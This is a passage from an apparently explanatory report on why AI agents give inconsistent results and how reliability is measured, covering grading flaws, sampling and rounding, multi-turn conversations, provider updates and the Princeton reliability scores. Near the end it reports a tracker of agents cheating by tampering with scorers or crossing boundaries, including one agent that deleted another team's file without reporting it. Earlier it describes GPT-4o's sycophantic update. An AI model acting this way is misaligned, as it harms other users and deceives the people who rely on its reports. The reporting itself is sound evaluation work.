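Mistakes in the tasks or the marking can also distort results. When Yao and colleagues checked 40 failed runs in their mock shop, they found that typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions had caused four of the failures, and they corrected those instructions. Their automatic marking can be too generous. It checks the final state of the shop's database and whether the customer received the required information, so an agent that processes a return without waiting for the customer's "yes" breaks the shop's rules but can still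 pass.

Such flaws distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. An agent can seem more consistent than it is when a wrong answer key makes a competent agent fail a task every time, or a leaked answer lets a weak one pass every time. The Princeton researchers found that almost every agent scored higher on safety and predictability once they removed tasks with grading errors.

Flaws in a benchmark matter most when the required success rate is high. If 2% of the tasks have wrong answer keys, a perfect agent scores 98%, and the result can't show that it is 99% reliable. Among METR's reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon are this sensitivity to broken tasks and the need for many more tasks, most of them very short. Even with flawless tasks, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time.

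## Why does the same request give different results?

The same request can give different results because of random choices inside the model, rounding on the provider's server, small changes in what an agent sees on the screen, or a software update between runs. Users also add variation when they phrase a request differently or leave out details and supply them later.

### Random words and rounding errors

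A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model suggesting a meeting day gives "Tuesday" a probability of 70% and "Thursday" 25%, it will suggest Thursday in about a quarter of runs. The runs then differ more and more, because the probabilities for each new token depend on the tokens before it. An agent's tool calls are also text, so these differences can change what the agent does.

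Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He reports sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

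The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

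The order in which numbers are added changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core of the processor can work through a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and add the parts at the end, which can give a slightly different total. The difference rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can determine which one ranks first. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

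Thinking Machines found that results differ mainly because the order of the calculations depends on the batch. Engineers often blame the unpredictable order in which the chip's cores finish their work, but repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time. When the company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The fix made processing slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix and 26 seconds without it.

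Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help when a model's most probable answer is wrong, and some providers don't let users choose the temperature. For example, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to run GPT-5 at temperature 1 when they tested it on OSWorld's desktop tasks.

### Taking the chance out of a desktop agent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues could remove the randomness in three smaller open models. They ran each OSWorld task three times with ordinary sampling, then three times at temperature 0 with calculations that did not depend on how requests were batched. The chance that all three runs of a task succeed (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.

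The study explains this kind of harm by suggesting that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen differs slightly from what it expected. That is plausible, but no experiment in the study tested it directly, and it doesn't explain why the other two models improved.

Even without random sampling, the runs differed. Qwen succeeded on 29.3% of single runs, but it succeeded on all three runs for only 16.6% of tasks. If the model's choices were fully repeatable, the remaining variation must have come from the computer it was operating, where a window may open slightly later or look slightly different.

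The researchers then fixed the agent's plan as well. They used a separate request to generate a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and the agent followed that plan on every run. Qwen's pass^3 returned to 21.9%, about where it had started. OpenCUA rose slightly further, to 18.8%, while UI-TARS dropped back to 16.9%. A plan written before the agent has tried the task can be bad, and an agent that follows it will repeat the same mistake in all three runs.

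Stronger models are also sensitive to details that have no bearing on the task. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hardly changed.

### Unclear instructions and changing plans

The same request can give different results when it leaves out a detail that matters. If a user asks an agent to "save the chart as a picture", the agent might reasonably choose one file format on Monday and another on Tuesday, but only one will open in the program the user has in mind. Some tasks in the OSWorld benchmark have the same problem, because the scripts that mark them check for details that aren't in the instructions.

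Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, without giving away how to do the task. In a separate test they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry up to five times. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed. In the other, a language model playing the user explained what was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

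| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with targeted feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions worked about as well as five extra attempts with vague ones. Kimi gained much more from the retries, and most of all from feedback.

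The retry results are better than a real user should expect. The simulated user had access to the grading signals and a full record of the agent's actions, which showed when a run had failed and what the marking script required. A person would have to notice the failure first. The clarified instructions also drew on the marking scripts, but this is less of a problem because people usually know what they want, even if they forget to write it down.

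Clearer instructions made the agents more accurate, and pass^3 (the share of tasks an agent completes in all three runs) rises with accuracy even if the agent is no more consistent. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, but the gap between its average and its pass^3 narrowed only from 12.2 points to 10.5. Claude's gap shrank from 9.0 points to 5.8, and Kimi's grew from 15.1 to 17.3. Vague instructions therefore explain many failures, but only a modest part of the variation between runs.

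Changes of plan explain some of the remaining variation. Starting from the clarified instructions, the researchers ran each task several times, noted what had worked and what had gone wrong, and gave the agent a plan based on those notes. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% in the first round, then rose to 66.2% in the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's score fell because it often solves tasks with code, and the system that reviewed the runs had trouble identifying what the code had changed.

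These plans came from runs of the same task, with correct labels for which runs had succeeded. The result is therefore most relevant to jobs that an office repeats, such as filling in the same weekly report, and provides little evidence about how an agent handles a new request.

### Different words for the same request

Chen and colleagues tested very small, harmless prompt changes, such as removing extra spaces or putting a label around the request. They found that such changes cause 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeating the identical prompt.

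That ratio is misleading because it divides the spread of results on single requests by the spread of average scores over 150 requests, and averages vary much less. The study's tables allow a like-for-like comparison. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, two harmless variants of a request led to different outcomes about 3% of the time, against about 1% for two runs of the same wording. The figures were about 3% and 0.1% for the smaller Llama model, and about 1% in both cases for the larger one. Rewording mattered for two of the three models, but nearly all requests had the same outcome either way.

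Larger changes to a request affect the results more. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking meetings and processing returns. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests, but in only 141 of 160 (88.1%) after Gupta paraphrased the requests, reordered their conditions, and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. With so few runs, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Irrelevant details and corrections also make a request harder to follow, so only part of the drop comes from wording alone.

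Wording can also affect the results when an assistant looks things up before answering, because the user's words may become the search query. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) rewrote 750 questions that each require several facts as lists of conversational clues containing the same information. A traditional keyword search found 45.6% of the relevant passages in its top five results with the original questions, but only 18.6% with the rewritten ones. Search methods that first had a language model pick out names or keywords were much less sensitive to the rewording. Answers based on them lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points out of 100, compared with 11.7 for keyword search. How much wording affects the same assistant can therefore depend on its search tool, which the user doesn't see.

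### Requests spread over several messages

People often start with a short request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the results. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and cut each into pieces. In one example, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes.

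The researchers ran every instruction ten times on each of 15 models, both in one message and in pieces. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces, even though the models could then make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. Putting the pieces in a single message as a list preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions explains little of the drop.

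In longer conversations, models could still do the tasks, but their results varied much more from run to run. Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored only 16% worse in the longer conversations, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

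Models gave different results when a request was spread over several messages than when it came all at once, because they tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers when the missing details arrived. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, which left room for more assumptions. Translation was an exception. When each message added two more sentences to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once, because new sentences did not change the right translation of the old ones.

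Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation much less when a user gives a request in pieces over several messages than when the whole request is in one message. For GPT-4o, it cut the gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 with a single message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with the request in pieces. GPT-4o mini's gap did not fall at all in the second case. One different word early on can change the model's answer, then the user's next message, and then the rest of the conversation.

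These results all come from simulated users, with another language model deciding which piece of the request to reveal next. Real people rarely reveal a request one fact at a time, but splitting the instructions into just two messages caused the problem in both models the researchers tested this way. They believe their figures understate the problem, because every simulated conversation eventually supplied all the necessary information. The figures could also overstate it, because a real user can object as soon as the model assumes something wrong.

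Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

Handa and Azad found a smaller drop, 11.7%, when they simulated conversations with ten models that could search for documents. Their tasks were factual questions with short answers, so the smaller drop doesn't show that models have improved. The pattern was still the same, with scores on the best runs falling by only 1.9 points while the gap between good and bad runs widened by 47%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but still lost 5.4 points on average. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, but its gap between good and bad runs nearly doubled.

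Two other studies suggest the problem can be fixed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) added a step that turns the user's scattered messages into one explicit instruction before the assistant answers, which improved both average scores and consistency. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until they had enough information to answer, using their own behaviour on complete requests as the guide, and largely closed the gap on the tasks it tested.

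Until such fixes are common, users can do something similar by hand. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to summarise everything it has been told and pasting the summary into a new conversation. Repeating the information in the old conversation works less well. GPT-4o scored 90.9 on four of the tasks when it got all the pieces in one opening message, but 76.6 when the user repeated them all at the end of a long exchange that still contained the model's earlier mistakes.

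### Changes made by the provider

A request can also give a different result because the provider has changed something. The name of the model often stays the same, so the answers may be the user's only sign of the change.

A company can update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. By spring 2025, a year after the model's launch, OpenAI had released five major updates to it in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on 24 and 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

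By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked for advice on the same problem every day that week could have received answers from the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. The company's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had seemed beneficial by itself. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

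Faults in the provider's computers can have a similar effect when nobody has changed the model at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025:

- The system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to the way the system shared out traffic then made it worse, and at the peak on 31 August it affected 16% of requests in one hour.
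- A faulty setting made some servers produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- A bug in the software that translates programs for Google's AI chips sometimes made the model lose the most probable next token. Whether this happened depended partly on the size of the batch, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The faults affected users unevenly. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go there too, while others noticed nothing. Anthropic says this made the reports contradictory and hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company also says it never lowers quality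 because of high demand, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse, and this time the cause was the scaffold. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
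- On 26 March it introduced a bug into sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when the user came back, but it did so again at every turn. Claude went on working while it steadily lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and most final answers to 100. A later test linked this to a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

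Developers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find it, partly because it appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle.

### What pinning a version can fix

Some providers let developers pin a model, which means requesting a fixed version by its exact name instead of the newest one. This protects against an update like the one to GPT-4o. People who don't build software on a model generally lack this option, and ordinary ChatGPT users could not stay on the earlier version in April 2025.

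| What changes | Does pinning the model help? |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model under the same name | Yes |
| An app automatically chooses a different model for each request | Yes, if the user can turn the automatic choice off |
| The scaffold gets new instructions or default settings | No, unless the user can fix those too |
| A server fault corrupts answers or misdirects requests | No |
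| Random sampling or the size of the batch changes the wording | No |
| The provider retires the version | Only until the retirement date |

The 2025 faults show the limits of pinning most clearly, since the affected requests had specified Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of supplier made more difference, as the misrouting peaked at 16% of requests on Anthropic's own service, but at 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. During the Claude Code problems, users could have avoided the lower reasoning setting by choosing a higher one, but most kept the default.

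Even in normal operation, one model name can cover several server set-ups. Chen and colleagues recorded the identifier that the supplier Groq returns for the system behind each answer, and saw 11 identifiers for one of two Llama models and eight for the other. This mattered little, because answers from the same set-up varied about as much as answers from different ones. Their software was also set to stop the experiment if the model's identity changed. That protects a comparison while it is running, but it cannot guarantee the same results a year later.

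### Which causes matter most

No experiment has varied all these causes on one system, so any ranking of them has to combine results from different models and tasks. The ranking also depends on the length of the task.

For a short request that contains everything the model needs, random sampling is the largest cause of different results. Setting the temperature to 0 removed 84% of the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs, and 58% of GPT-4o mini's. Harmless rewording and rounding are much smaller causes, each changing the outcome of only a few requests in a hundred when the temperature was 0.

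In long tasks and conversations, missing information matters most. Spreading a request over several messages more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, and setting the temperature to 0 did little to close it. On OSWorld, clearer instructions raised pass^3 by 12 points for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude, although much of that gain came from higher accuracy. Changes of plan and cosmetic differences on the screen probably matter next most, with effects of roughly 4 to 8 points in the models that were sensitive to them. Random sampling seems to matter about as much, but the evidence comes from three weaker models, and removing it made one of them worse.

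Provider changes are hard to rank against other causes because they happen only occasionally. They may have no effect on most days, but a single update can change the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive at once. They are also the hardest cause for a user to identify. Anthropic received the first complaints about its 2025 faults in early August but did not open an investigation until late that month.

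## Are newer models more reliable, or only more capable?

Newer models are much more accurate than those of 2024 and somewhat more reliable. Their confidence matches their overall success rate better and they break fewer rules, but there is less evidence that they behave the same way every time or that their confidence is lower when an answer is wrong. Most of this evidence comes from the Princeton study, in which Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026.

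### How the Princeton team tested 15 models

The Princeton team tested every model on two benchmarks, GAIA and the mock airline desk from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web searches, calculations or reading files, and each has one short correct answer. The airline desk has 50 tasks, but another research group had found errors in 24 of them, so the team used only the other 26.

The researchers varied the conditions to test the different dimensions of reliability:

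- The agent ran every task five times in the same words, at temperature 0 if the model allowed it.
- GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitated hurried typing. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".
- Software made tool calls fail at random, with a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error.
- Data and tools changed format. A departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM, for example.
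- After each task, the agent looked back over its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
- GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

The faults were milder than the 20% figure suggests. In the study's published pseudocode, the software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments followed this pseudocode, the agent saw an error on only about 2% of calls. Some of the rewritten requests were also easier than the originals. One version of the Eiffel Tower question names France and Paris, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

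### How the consistency and robustness scores work

To score outcome consistency on a task, the researchers take p, the share of runs that succeed, and calculate (2p − 1)²:

- Five successes out of five, or none, give a score of 1.
- Four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.
- Three successes give (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

Each task's score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeed and p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. The variance is largest when half the runs succeed, which gives a score of 0. One failure in five runs lowers the score from 1 to 0.36. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

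An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent. Scoring consistency this way helps keep it separate from accuracy, but a high score isn't always a good sign. For example, the least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80.

The study's preprint, released before the conference paper, used a faulty formula that also appears in Princeton University's *Methodology*. The formula divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1. The variance included a correction meant for estimating a whole population from a small sample, which multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1), or 1.25 for five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Four successes out of five counted as no more consistent than three, and agents looked less consistent than they were.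 Four readers independently reported the mistake, and all the scores below are from the corrected version.

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on the rewritten requests divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers calculate robustness to faults and to format changes in the same way. Because the ratio compares averages, it doesn't show whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks. If rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the score is still 1. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested harmless prompt changes.

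### How the confidence scores work

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and succeeds on 45, then reports 60% confidence on the other 40 and succeeds on 20. The study would score its confidence in three ways:

- **Calibration** is 1 − Σ (n/N) × |success rate − average confidence|, where the sum runs over groups of tasks with similar confidence, n is the size of a group and N is the total. The gaps here are 15 points for 60 tasks and 10 points for 40, so the score is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87.
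- **Discrimination** compares every success with every failure, and is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Ties count as half. The 65 successes and 35 failures make 2,275 pairs, of which 900 are in the right order and 1,075 are ties, for a score of 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5.
- **The Brier score**, in the form used here, is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent gets 0.77.

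The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. An agent that reported 50% on every task would score 0.75 regardless of its results. Nine of the 15 agents on the tracker score lower than that, so their stated confidence was worse by this measure than a constant 50%. An agent that reported 100% every time would get a score equal to its accuracy.

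The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Consistency is itself an average of three measures: whether outcomes match, whether the agent takes similar steps, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score.

### What improved and what did not

The table combines the lowest and highest scores on Princeton's tracker, averaged over the two benchmarks, with the trends that Rabanser and colleagues report.

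| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | Large improvement |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | Small improvement |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | Clear improvement |
| Rule compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | Clear improvement |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | No dependable improvement on both benchmarks |
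| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | Better at the airline desk, flat or worse on GAIA |

Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks are easier to do consistently because the agent has a fixed set of tools and few valid ways to reach the answer. On GAIA, an agent that reads a reworded question slightly differently may start a different web search and get further from the answer with each step.

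Calibration improved most in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated on GAIA, and Opus 4.7 was the only model whose confidence was consistently lower than its accuracy there. Every model was badly overconfident on the airline tasks, and only the newer Claude models were modestly better.

On GAIA, newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately than older ones (calibration), but they were no better at identifying which questions they would get wrong (discrimination). Discrimination did improve at the airline desk, but from a very low level. For most models, keeping only the highest-confidence answers there worked no better than keeping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than random, and only modestly.

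The agents broke rules less often, but the remaining violations can be costly. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. One agent with 79.0% accuracy has a safety score of 0.97, although it broke a rule on about 6% of tasks and the average violation was roughly medium in severity. The score is high because it is calculated by multiplying the frequency of violations by their severity and subtracting the result from 1.

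More accurate agents were generally more reliable. The six most accurate agents on the tracker also have the six highest reliability scores. The link is weak among the less accurate agents. For example, one with 27.6% accuracy has a reliability score of 0.76, while one with 52.8% accuracy scores 0.73.

The corrected figures also suggest that consistency has improved somewhat. The four most accurate agents have outcome consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87, and no other agent scores above 0.80. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because an agent's lowest possible score depends on its accuracy. It is 0.36 for an agent with 80% accuracy and 0 for one with 50%. A rough way to allow for this is to measure how far each agent's score is from its lowest possible value towards 1. The four most accurate agents are 71% to 80% of the way, and the others 55% to 73%. This difference is real, but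 much smaller than the difference in accuracy.

### Why larger models can vary more

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than small ones, but small models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model can do a task in more ways. A coding agent asked to check what people type into a login form might start with the web page on one run, the server on the next and the tests on a third. Any of these can work, but each allows different mistakes.

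The agents' action records fit this explanation. The researchers compared successful runs of the same task and found that every agent was more consistent in the kinds of action it took than in their order. Scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for kinds of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. However, the study did not test whether tasks with more varied routes also had more varied outcomes, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. Small models may also be consistent partly because they fail the same hard tasks every time.

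More capable agents also varied in how much work they did. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on GAIA's harder questions, and the cost of a run became less predictable for most models. Unpredictable costs matter to a company with a fixed budget, but a customer who gets the right refund both times may not care that one run took twice as many steps. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful and suggest not scoring agents on how similar their steps are when that similarity doesn't matter.

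Differences in temperature settings may have made some newer models look less consistent. Six of the 15 models, all released in December 2024 or later, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Providers did not let the researchers set the temperature of these models, so they ran at default settings, while the other nine ran at temperature 0. Reasoning models were still more reliable than comparable models on average, though not more consistent on the airline-desk tasks.

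### Accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare

The study's main chart shows accuracy rising steeply and reliability rising slowly. But a gain of 0.1 in the reliability score has no obvious equivalent in percentage points of accuracy, so comparing the two slopes isn't enough to show that reliability is improving too slowly.

Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and had little room to rise, since 12 of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 on it. The agents at the top and bottom of the tracker differ by 0.02 in robustness, 0.10 in consistency and 0.41 in Brier score. More than three quarters of the difference in overall reliability therefore comes from the Brier score, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. That score tends to rise with accuracy, so some of the gain may not be a separate improvement in reliability.

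In their essay *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues point out that reliability can improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. If the reliability score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 1 within a few years. They don't expect the rate to hold, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

If so, the fair comparison is the factor by which each shortfall has shrunk. From the worst score on the tracker to the best, the failure rate falls from 83.3% to 20.0%, a factor of about four. The shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of about 2.4. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than it appears to on the chart.

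A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, objected to the equal weights. A bank, for example, would care far more about wrong payments than about variation in running costs. The reviewer also asked whether some of the twelve measures overlap, in which case the total would count the same strength twice. The Princeton team says users should choose their own weights and look at the separate measures. This is good advice, and for the same reasons the separate trends are better evidence than the overall score.

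### How accurate would an agent have to be?

If an agent were accurate enough, its remaining failures might be too rare for their pattern to matter. In their essay, the Princeton researchers say that agents working on their own in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level.

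For an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, 99% accuracy means ten failures a day. At 99.9% it fails once a day, and at 99.999% once every hundred days. Whether one unpredictable failure a day is acceptable depends on what the agent does. It would probably be tolerable if a shop mislabelled a parcel, but not if a hospital gave a patient the wrong dose.

The best agent on the tracker fails a fifth of the tasks. Later models are also far from the target on harder work. The best result on Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks, is 45.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

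The team also argues that accuracy will stay well below 100% because researchers will keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. This argument is less convincing for everyday use. A travel office that needs an agent to change flights is unaffected by harder benchmarks. On a narrow job that stays the same, accuracy could become high enough to make the distinction unimportant.

Showing that an agent had reached the target would take a much larger test than the Princeton airline test, which had 130 ordinary runs per model. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent is at least 99.9% accurate, and about 300,000 for 99.999%.

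### The limits of two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are too few to describe reliability in general. The benchmarks cover customer service and research questions, but not medicine, law or finance, where the PREreview reviewer expects different failures and stricter requirements. The same models also showed different trends on the two benchmarks, so a third benchmark could show another trend. A model that is 80% accurate fails only about five of the 26 airline tasks in each round, which gives very little evidence about whether it can predict its own failures.

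The team used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have changed the results considerably. The same group runs Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, which includes CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with a scaffold that used Claude Code than with the group's earlier scaffold. After also correcting some grading errors, the group declared the benchmark solved. That result concerns accuracy, but scaffolds also include retries, checks and requests for human approval, which could plausibly improve reliability as much. The team plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

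One weakness in the measurement of rule-breaking is that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged the work of models released up to two years later. The researchers have not yet checked its judgments against those of people. They measured confidence using the agents' own reports. More elaborate methods exist, but some need internal probabilities that most users of commercial models can't see.

None of this overturns the finding that newer models improved unevenly. The evidence is strongest for these models in these two settings, and much weaker for the broader claim in Rabanser and colleagues' summary for general readers that leading models have become "only slightly more reliable".

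### Models released since May 2026

The evidence on models released after May 2026 is less complete because the Princeton tracker has no results for them. On ShellBench's everyday chores, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still showed a gap between its average success rate and the share of chores it completed on every try.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on another aspect of reliability, whether agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and the agent repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

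In one scenario, the agent has to free space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
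| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Princeton study, the three providers had similar overall reliability. The two results are compatible because the Princeton study's overall reliability score excludes rule-breaking, the closest thing it measured to cheating.

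A low cheating rate does not mean that an agent is accurate or consistent, because an agent that tries honestly and fails every time would have a cheating rate of 0%. Cheating, like leaked answers, can make an agent look more accurate and consistent than it is. Cheating may also be a sign of wider problems. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

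Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them. This protects against leaked answers like those the Princeton team found in its own GAIA setup, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble ordinary work.

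## Can users tell which tasks the system will get wrong?

Users can only partly predict which tasks a system will get wrong. They judge what it can do from the few things they have seen it do, which works poorly when its abilities are uneven. Confident wording, long explanations and reports that a task is finished can mislead them further.

### How people judge a tool from a few answers

People who see a model answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary maths too, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. People make the same kind of inference about each other. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the "human generalization function" in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and measure it with a survey that produced 18,972 examples.

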